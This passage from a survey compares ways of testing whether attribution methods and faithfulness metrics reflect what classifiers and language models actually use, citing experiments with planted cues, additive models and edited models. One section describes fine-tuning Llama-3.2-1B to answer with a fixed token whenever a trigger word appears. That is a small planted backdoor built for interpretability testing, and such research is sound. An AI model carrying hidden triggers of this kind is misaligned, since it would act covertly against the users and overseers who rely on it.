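With text, researchers can avoid the problem by giving each class its own visible cue, as with "a" and "the". Bastings and colleagues' shortcuts are also mostly safe, because each label has its own token or token order, and the classifier still has to classify reviews without special tokens by their sentiment.

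Even a cue that the model must use can contain more tokens than the model needs. Any one article reveals the label of a beer review, so a model could use the first and ignore the rest. The attribution share for all the articles together should still be close to 1, but a faithful ranking would lose recall for leaving out articles the model never used. Zhou and colleagues therefore require only that a rationale contain at least one article.

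Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) chose a different standard in *GECOBench*. They wrote 1,610 sentences in male, female and non-binary versions, so that "She loves to spend time with her favorite cat" also appears with "he" and "his", and trained BERT to tell the versions apart. Only the altered words carry information about the label, and they count an explanation as correct if it highlights these words. They prefer this "data-centric" standard because they think describing features as "used" by a model invites misinterpretation.

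BERT may associate other words in a sentence with men or women because of its pretraining texts. If those associations influence its output, a faithful explanation should highlight those words, but the data-centric standard would penalize it for doing so. Wilming and colleagues found that explanations improved when they retrained more of BERT's layers, especially the embeddings. Retraining may have removed some of the model's old associations rather than made the attribution methods more accurate.

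### Weaker cues and larger models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, object that earlier tests with planted cues covered only extreme cases. They planted actors' names in IMDB review excerpts, with one name for positive reviews and another for negative ones, and trained GPT-2 to classify the excerpts. Swapping one actor's name for another leaves an ordinary review, so the change in accuracy measures how much the model relies on the name without the strange inputs that deletion produces.

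When the names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, the model classified 84% of positive test reviews correctly. Replacing the original actor's name with the "negative" actor's lowered accuracy to 54%. In negative reviews, inserting the "positive" actor's name lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, they determined the model's predictions almost completely. Even a name that appeared in only 0.1% of the reviews, and matched its label only 80% of the time, lowered accuracy by 4 points.

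These cues are more realistic, but the reference is less certain. At 0.3%, the model still classified more than half of the positive reviews correctly despite the misleading name, so the name did not determine those verdicts. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore tested whether the name scored higher than a random name in the same review, which is an easier test to pass than whether it ranked first.

LIME and a new method both separated planted from random names better than integrated gradients did. The new method looks for the attention heads that push the output towards a label and traces their effect back to individual tokens. It needs one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. But Eshuijs and colleagues designed the new method after studying how the same kind of model processes the same planted names, so the comparison favours it.

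In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) planted a cue by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to answer with one fixed token whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. A second version of the model responded to the trigger more reliably but did worse on other tasks. The table shows how well each method concentrated its attribution on the trigger word (1 is best).

| Attribution method | First version | More reliable version |
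|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values, by sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| SHAP, by regression | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, but the scores in the first are close to zero. If the first model often failed to respond to the trigger, the trigger was not a valid reference for those prompts and the low scores are weak evidence about the methods, which is why step 4 of Bastings and colleagues' protocol matters.

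Leave-one-out's perfect score is also partly due to the design, which uses only one trigger and so rules out the redundancy that makes leave-one-out fail in the OR model. Integrated gradients did badly both in this study and in Bastings and colleagues' tests of BERT. Lee and colleagues suspect that the straight path from the baseline to the input is unsuitable for language, because there are no words halfway between two tokens.

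### Models that are sums of known parts

Another way to know the answer is to build a model whose contributions follow from its equations. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models of the form

F(x) = Σ_j f_j(x_{D_j})

where each part f_j depends on a small group of features D_j. The parts can be curves, small neural networks or random formulas, but the model only adds up their outputs. The value of f_j for a given input is therefore exactly what that group of features contributed.

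An attribution method usually gives one score per feature, but the model may have a single contribution for two features that interact. Carmichael and Scheirer's matching algorithm groups each part of the model with the scores that share a feature with it, then compares the total contribution of the parts in each group with the total of the scores. For example, if one part adds 3 to the output when a review contains both "not" and "funny", the scores for the two words should add up to 3. A method that scores "not" 3 and "funny" 0 would still pass, so the test doesn't check how tokens rank within a group.

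They compared five methods on 2,000 random formulas and on models of house prices, criminal defendants, credit applicants and handwritten digits. The error was the cosine distance between the true and estimated contributions, which is zero when the estimates are in the right proportions. On the real data, SHAP's error ranged from 0.000 to 0.049 and LIME's from 0.062 to 0.949. On the random formulas, all the methods got worse as features and interactions were added.

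SHAP has an advantage in this comparison. When a model is a sum of separate parts, the exact Shapley values for the features in each part add up to that part's contribution minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before they compare, so exact Shapley values would always pass. LIME estimates a different quantity, so it can be counted wrong even when its estimate is accurate. For example, if a part of the model is x² and x is 3, the contribution is 9, but a straight line with the same slope at that point has a coefficient of 6, and multiplying it by 3 gives 18.

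### Adding features that do not matter

It is often easier to know that a feature is irrelevant than to know which features matter. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, used this to test FeatureSHAP, which gives Shapley scores to segments of a prompt instead of single tokens. They inserted an irrelevant sentence, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves, into prompts for writing or summarising code. They kept only the prompts for which the model's output stayed exactly the same, and measured the added sentence's share of the total attribution.

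FeatureSHAP gave these sentences between 1% and 5% on average, and random scores gave them 16% to 19%. In a harder version, the added segment came from another prompt in the same collection. Vitale and colleagues compared FeatureSHAP with GPT-5-mini, which read the prompt and the output and estimated the importance of each segment. FeatureSHAP gave the added segment a lower average score in five of eight comparisons, and GPT-5-mini did so in three. GPT-5-mini never ran the model it was explaining, so a method can do well on this test just by recognising text that looks out of place.

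A second weakness is that the filter favors leave-one-out. Vitale and colleagues kept only prompts for which removing the added segment changes nothing, so leave-one-out would get a perfect score on all of them. FeatureSHAP also removes other segments, and the added segment may affect the output when they are missing, in which case a small positive score for it could be correct. Vitale and colleagues call low scores for irrelevant segments necessary but not sufficient, since a method could pass this test and still rank all the relevant segments in the wrong order.

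### Does the result carry over to natural text?

The main objection to all these tests is that artificial cues and models are too simple. *Tracr* (2023), which presents a tool for turning a known program into transformer weights, warns that results on such models may not generalise to real ones. Carmichael and Scheirer defend their additive models by arguing that ordinary neural networks contain more interactions, so a method that does badly on the additive models should not be expected to do well on a network nobody understands.

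This defence assumes that the artificial model is easier for the method in every way that matters, which is not always true. Lee and colleagues also built networks by hand, including one in which some features cancel the effect of others. Integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on this network and 0.060 on a network trained to do the same task. They suspect that cancellation reduces the gradient to zero in the hand-built network, while the trained network spreads the calculation over many units. *Tracr* also warns that some methods may depend on properties that only trained models have.

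A method's failure to find a planted shortcut is harder to excuse when the model is an ordinary trained one. Bastings and colleagues' BERT models have the same design as the ones developers use, and in the single-token test, the token #0 or #1 alone determines the label. If gradient times input misses that token in most SST-2 sentences, developers have little reason to trust it to find a subtler cue in BERT.

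Success on a planted shortcut is much weaker evidence. Gradient times input had perfect precision for the LSTM on single tokens in IMDB reviews but only 0.35 on tokens in context. Gradient length was nearly perfect for BERT but found only about half of the tokens in the LSTM's two-token shortcuts. Since a method can succeed on one planted shortcut and fail on another, it may well fail on a natural review, where many words may each have a small effect and none determines the label.

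In the film review, gradient length ranks "eastwood" first and two other methods rank it last. The planted tests are a good reason to trust gradient length here if the model uses the name as it would use #0, but they are much weaker evidence about which ranking is right if the name only changes the probability slightly.

Results from a related field suggest that clean experiments can overstate how well a method works. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tested methods that trace what a language model has learned back to its training documents. The experimenters trained models on invented facts, so only the documents stating those facts could be the source. When they made the data more realistic by adding repetition and distracting documents, the methods consistently did worse.

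Planted answers can expose software bugs even if the results do not carry over to natural data. Lee and colleagues built a network in which certain features add the same amount to every class's logit and so cannot affect the probabilities. DeepLIFT should give these features no credit, but the version in Captum, a popular software library, gave them a great deal. The cause was a normalisation step in the wrong place, and moving it reduced the error from 62.9 to zero.

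Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before analysing a real model. The developer trains a similar model that must use a known cue, then checks whether the planned attribution method finds it. The closer the planted cue is to the one the developer fears, the more useful the result. Someone worried about actors' names would learn more from planting names at a realistic frequency than from planting #0. An auditor who has the finished model but not the training data cannot do this, and a developer can plant only the kinds of cue they have thought of.

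## Do the substitutes approximate the same thing?

Suppose a film review contains the words "awful", "dreadful" and "utterly", and a classifier responds only to these three. "Awful" and "dreadful" are interchangeable, and "utterly" strengthens either of them. The probability of "negative" is 0.9 when the review has "utterly" and at least one of the other two words, 0.6 when it has "awful" or "dreadful" but not "utterly", and 0.2 when it has only "utterly". Comprehensiveness and sufficiency rate four possible explanations as follows:

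| Tokens selected | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "utterly" | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
| "awful" | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| "awful" and "dreadful" | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| "awful" and "utterly" | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |

The best single word is "utterly" by comprehensiveness and "awful" by sufficiency. The best pair also depends on which score is used. The pair with the best comprehensiveness leaves out "utterly", so no ranking of the three words has the best comprehensiveness for both one word and two.

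Both scores are exactly right about how the output changes, so a better replacement rule would not help.

Shanklin and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can contradict one another. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output predicted from the attribution scores and the actual change. Their model has four features and an output of 20. Removing a single feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature.

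| Scores given to the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency of the top two (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness of the top two (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best by one measure. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but the model outputs only 1 when it keeps that explanation's top two features and loses the other two. Adding a feature never lowers this model's output, so the measures can disagree even when no feature works against the prediction.

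Constructed models show only that such reversals are possible. Chan and colleagues found one in a trained convolutional network, for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Of four attribution methods, LIME's token ranking scored best by the decision-flip fraction and worst by sufficiency, and the reverse was true of leave-one-out.

### Testing the metrics themselves

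Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, and applied them to faithfulness metrics for image classifiers. One test treats every image as a judge who ranks the attribution methods by their scores on that image. Krippendorff's alpha then measures how well the judges agree:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

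Here D_o is the observed disagreement between images and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose a metric ranks method A above method B on 80% of a large set of images. The rankings for two images picked at random then differ 32% of the time, compared with 50% for random rankings, so α is 1 − 0.32/0.5 = 0.36.

Tomsett and colleagues concluded that the metrics can be statistically unreliable and inconsistent, and that the rankings of attribution methods they produce can be untrustworthy. They also found that papers calculate these metrics differently, which significantly affects the results. Sarpong and Commey summarise the findings by saying that the method one metric ranks highest is often the one another ranks lowest. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the order of attribution methods under deletion and insertion scores depends heavily on one choice in the calculation,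 the replacement rule.

However, a low alpha may mean either that the metric is noisy or that method A really is more faithful on some images and less faithful on others. In the example with 80%, a test on 1,000 images would show clearly which method scores better on average. The low alpha matters more to someone who wants to judge a single explanation.

A high alpha would not show that a metric is valid either. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) points out that reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. For example, a metric that ranked attribution methods alphabetically would have an alpha of 1 because the order would never change, but it would not measure how good the methods are.

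A second test from the same study, inter-method reliability, uses Spearman's coefficient to check whether images that score high for one attribution method also score high for the others. Passing it is weak evidence of validity, because if the classifier is fragile on some images, deleting almost anything from them lowers the output, and all the methods score high on those images.

Diagnosticity, which Chan and colleagues estimated with random rankings, tests validity more directly. For a metric F and two explanations u and v, the formal definition is

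D(F) = P(F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v)

Chan and colleagues drew 8,000 pairs for each of six combinations of model and dataset. Comprehensiveness had the highest diagnosticity in three combinations and monotonicity in the other three. For the convolutional networks, average diagnosticity was nearly the same for comprehensiveness (75.5%), sufficiency (75.1%) and monotonicity (74.9%). Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, partly because they need far fewer runs of the model.

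Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee that the assumed order of each pair is correct, but they prove that if it is wrong with probability at most ε, the estimate is off by at most ε. The value of ε is unknown but probably small, since most attribution methods find planted tokens much more often than chance.

Even a perfect estimate of diagnosticity would not show whether two metrics approximate the same thing. For BERT, comprehensiveness failed to rate the attribution method's ranking as better in about 23% of pairs, and sufficiency failed to in about 26%. The two metrics could therefore disagree on only about 3% of pairs, if their failures overlap as much as possible, or on almost 50%, if their failures never overlap.

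### Pairs with a known order

Random scores are an easy baseline to beat. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited language models to create harder pairs. They studied explanations that a model writes in ordinary sentences, not token rankings.

One version of a model is given the false information that the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both should answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. For the first version, a good metric should score it higher than "Rihanna is a lawyer". Diagnosticity is how often a metric scores the faithful explanation higher, so guessing would give 0.5.

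Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Four of them alter the model's written reasoning and measure how its answer changes. A fifth, CC-SHAP, compares the input tokens that contribute to the answer with those that contribute to the explanation. The table shows results for these five on two tasks, checking facts and counting the objects in a category, when the model reasons before it answers.

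| Metric | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Add mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 |

Replacing the reasoning with dots gave the best result for one model on the factual task and the worst for the other. Paraphrasing was the most dependable, but it beat guessing by a statistically significant margin in only five of eight tests. No metric beat guessing by a significant margin on a third task, which requires several steps of reasoning.

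Some of the lowest scores are due to ties, which count as failures. The other two metrics give coarse scores and usually rate both explanations the same, so their diagnosticity was between 0 and 0.077. For Qwen on facts, a yes-or-no version of the test with dots scored 0.008, while the continuous version scored 0.824.

The design also depends on the edit working. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other explanation in the pair. It nearly always did for facts. On a fourth task, about analogies between cities and countries, it did less than half the time, so it is doubtful that the supposedly faithful explanations in those pairs are the more faithful ones.

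None of these scores apply to comprehensiveness or sufficiency, but the same design could test both. A researcher could train two classifiers to label a review the same way based on different words, then check whether each classifier's own words get the better deletion score. This would be a harder test than distinguishing LIME from random numbers.

### Labelled lines in vulnerable code

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, compared deletion scores with the lines of code that cause or repair security flaws. They applied ten explanation methods to seven detectors, using SARD, a collection of standard test programs, and a collection of functions from real open-source projects. They included only vulnerable code that the detectors had correctly flagged.

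The deletion scores varied greatly with the data. When Cheng and colleagues removed the seven tokens that LIME ranked highest, the average output of the detector SySeVR fell by 0.86 on SARD but by 0.22 on the real projects. The average output of another detector, VulDeePecker, fell by 0.65 on SARD and 0.39 on the real projects.

Random explanations could also score well. Four of the detectors represent a program as a graph, and for these the study used versions of both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. On the real projects, randomly selected nodes scored well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the sufficiency score was inadequate and relied mainly on comprehensiveness. Perhaps the detectors tend to label a program "vulnerable" whenever most of it is missing, in which case almost any selection would count as sufficient.

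They then measured the share of tokens in the labelled lines that each explanation included, which is a form of recall. The table gives results for SySeVR on SARD, with seven tokens selected.

| Method | Fall in output after deletion | Share of the repaired lines' tokens found |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Gradient times input | 0.65 | 0.19 |
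| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Random | 0.13 | 0.15 |

DeepLIFT ranks last of the five methods on deletion but first on the repaired lines, although the differences in the last column are small. All the methods fell well short of 0.86, the best possible share with seven tokens. For VulDeePecker, however, DeepLIFT came last on both measures. Cheng and colleagues report little correlation between the two measures overall.

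This is weaker evidence against deletion scores than it may seem. Steenhoek and colleagues found that a detector can correctly flag a program without using the lines at fault, and a faithful explanation would then miss those lines. Cheng and colleagues suspect the same of their detectors, since the detectors still flagged many programs as vulnerable after the researchers had repaired them by hand. The labels are also imperfect, especially for the real projects, where they come from the lines that programmers changed in a patch.

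The variation between datasets could also arise because some models' outputs change more easily than others', as in the comparison of BERT with RoBERTa. The reversals between methods on a single detector and dataset are harder to dismiss, but that comparison is between faithfulness and relevance to the task, which are different properties.

### One target and noisy instruments

One view is that the metrics disagree because they are imperfect measures of a single quantity, faithfulness. Diagnosticity depends on something like this view, since it requires one of two explanations to be more faithful whichever metric is being tested. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) also depends on it, and changes how classifiers are trained so that a metric ranks attribution methods more consistently from image to image.

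People who hold this view expect the disagreements to shrink as the measures improve. Many known sources of error remain to be worked on, including unfamiliar inputs, random replacement words and small samples. They can also point out that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and monotonicity all rank real attribution methods above random scores about three quarters of the time, which would be surprising if the three had nothing in common.

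The substitutes can have something in common without approximating the same thing. A random ranking is likely to be bad whether the aim is to find words the prediction depends on or words that are enough to produce it. But the two aims lead to different rankings in closer comparisons, such as whether "utterly" should rank above "awful".

The example with "utterly" counts against the view that the metrics are merely noisy, because neither score contains any noise. Calling one of the scores biased would require knowing what it should measure, just as calling a thermometer biased requires knowing what temperature is. We would have to say whether the classifier relied more on "utterly" or on "awful". The example already gives all the facts about the classifier's behaviour, and they don't settle the question.

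Sarpong and Commey advise researchers to use several metrics and report where they disagree. This is sensible whether or not the metrics measure the same quantity, but averaging them makes sense only if they do. In that case, if their errors are independent, the average is more accurate than any single metric. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency are different quantities, the average of 0.3 for one and 0.7 for the other has no clear meaning.

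### One requirement and several claims

Shanklin and colleagues defend the other view. They argue that faithfulness requires an explanation to make an accurate claim about the model, but does not specify which claim. A metric therefore has to specify the claim it tests, and different metrics specify different claims.

They describe each metric by three components. The first is a set of comparisons, meaning the altered inputs on which to run the model. The second is an assessment, a rule for what counts in the explanation's favour when the output for an altered input is compared with the original output. The third is an aggregation, which combines the assessments into one number. In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation E is

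Faith(E) = A_ω [ ℓ(ω) ]

where ω runs over the comparisons, ℓ is the assessment and A is the aggregation. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Six of them are:

| Metric | Comparisons | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Selected tokens removed | The output falls | Mean |
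| AOPC | Top tokens removed, at several sizes | The output falls | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only selected tokens kept | The output stays high | Mean |
| Insertion curve | Top tokens restored, at several sizes | The output is high | Mean |
| Infidelity | A chosen range of small or large changes | The scores predict the change closely | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of a fixed size removed | The fall goes with the total score of the set | Correlation |

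The other two add noise to the highest-ranked features or to the rest, instead of removing them. In the table, AOPC and comprehensiveness have the same assessment but different comparisons, whereas sufficiency differs from comprehensiveness in both.

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of disagreement. People may have rival concepts of faithfulness, specify a shared concept differently, or agree on a specification but measure it with different procedures. They argue that the eight metrics differ mainly in the second way. All eight score an explanation by the model's outputs, which suggests a shared concept. Because the rewritten versions reproduce each metric's ranking exactly, the differences come from which quantities are measured rather than how well they are measured.

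The last step does not follow as easily as they suggest, because two metrics with different formulas can still have the same target. A mercury thermometer responds to the volume of a liquid and an electrical one to the resistance of a wire. Someone could write an exact and different formula for each, and both would still measure temperature.

Their separate argument, about what an explanation means, is better. A list of attribution scores can't be accurate or inaccurate until someone specifies what the scores mean. A reader could take them as predictions of how the output will change, as an order of importance or as a way to select a few important tokens. The explanation that scored the four features 12, 3, 2 and 1 is perfect as a prediction of what happens when one feature changes at a time, but it fails badly if its top two features are supposed to be enough on their own.

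The evidence for a shared concept is partly a result of how Shanklin and colleagues chose their metrics. Their framework admits only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. This excludes retraining tests, as well as the view that faithfulness concerns the path of the computation inside the network. That view is a rival concept of faithfulness, and choosing comparisons and assessments would not settle the dispute between the two. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of metric they studied. They also allow that some choices, such as the replacement rule, could be part of the claim in one setting and only a source of measurement error in another.

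### Reasons for refusing a loan

If the claim depends on the use, a specific use should help determine the metric. Shanklin and colleagues test this idea on the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a notice must state the "principal reasons" for the decision. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which amounts to a legal requirement of faithfulness.

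In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons given in the notice. They group related features of an application into factors and compare the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. They use Shapley values to divide the difference between the two scores among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure is equivalent to choosing the notice with the best score on a version of faithfulness correlation. They then examine whether the setting justifies the procedure's reference profile and its treatment of interactions.

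The setting narrows the choice of reference. A refused applicant wants to know why the lender did not approve the loan, so the comparison should be with an approved applicant. One of the regulator's example methods uses the averages of applicants at or slightly above the passing score. A reference close to that score also serves the educational purpose of the notice, because it shows the applicant where the application fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although its illustration uses a much stronger profile, with every feature at the favourable 75th percentile.

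Ranking factors is harder when they interact. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of no default.) Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley values are 2 for each of the interacting factors, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries. A notice that lists the two factors with the highest Shapley values therefore lists late payments and inquiries.

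But correcting either of the interacting factors alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Calculating comprehensiveness and sufficiency for this example shows that the two scores again favour different answers:

| Factors named | Sum of Shapley values | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
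|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Late payments and credit use | 5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Short history and credit use | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

An applicant who wants to know what to correct has reason to prefer the second notice, while the first suits someone who wants to know which factors are enough to produce a high score when everything else is at the reference level.

Shanklin and colleagues reject a general rule that lenders should rank factors by what happens when each one alone improves. When either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, improving only one leaves the penalty in place, so both would score zero, like the words in the OR model. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice count against the Wells Fargo ranking in some cases but do not determine what should replace it. Their method helped to choose a reference but left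 the question about interactions open, so knowing what an explanation is for does not always determine a single metric.

### When retraining changes the order

A theorem from May 2026 concerns a different conflict, between describing one model and describing all the models that the same training could have produced. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can have three properties at once when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated with one another. The properties are:

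- **Faithful:** if a model gives feature j a higher attribution score than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure produces.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

The proof's one assumption is that, for any two features in a correlated group, some trained model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. Suppose "superb" and "excellent" nearly always occur together in the training reviews. Training with one random seed produces a model that relies more on "superb", and training with another produces a model that relies more on "excellent". A complete ranking has to put one of the words first, say "superb". A stable ranking has to keep that order for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the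 second.

Correlation makes the assumption plausible but does not guarantee it. Caraker and colleagues derive it for training procedures that involve chance and treat the correlated features symmetrically. They list three exceptions: the features are uncorrelated, training always produces the same model, or the training procedure has a built-in preference for one of the features. The third may matter for text, because every classifier fine-tuned from BERT starts with the same pretrained weights, which could favour "superb" over "excellent" in every run.

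The theorem is about global importance, the average influence of a feature over a whole dataset, not about the tokens of one review. But the same proof would work for one review if two training runs gave opposite scores to two of its tokens.

"Faithful" also has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere: the ranking follows the attribution scores. The theorem therefore assumes that the scores describe each model correctly. Under the theorem, a ranking of one fixed model can still be faithful and complete, and lacks only the guarantee that retraining would give the same order. For two perfectly symmetric features, two independent training runs give opposite orders half the time.

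The other option is to give up completeness. Caraker and colleagues train several models, average their attribution scores and treat features with equal averages as tied. In an experiment on artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, the order of two correlated features changed in 18.7% of comparisons between single models, but in 3.7% of comparisons between averages over 25 models. The average describes what models of this kind tend to learn, but it may be wrong about the one model a lender uses. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's own scores with a warning that they are unstable.

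Deletion scores describe the model under test, whereas retraining tests provide more information about the data and the training procedure. The two can therefore disagree about a token even when both are accurate.
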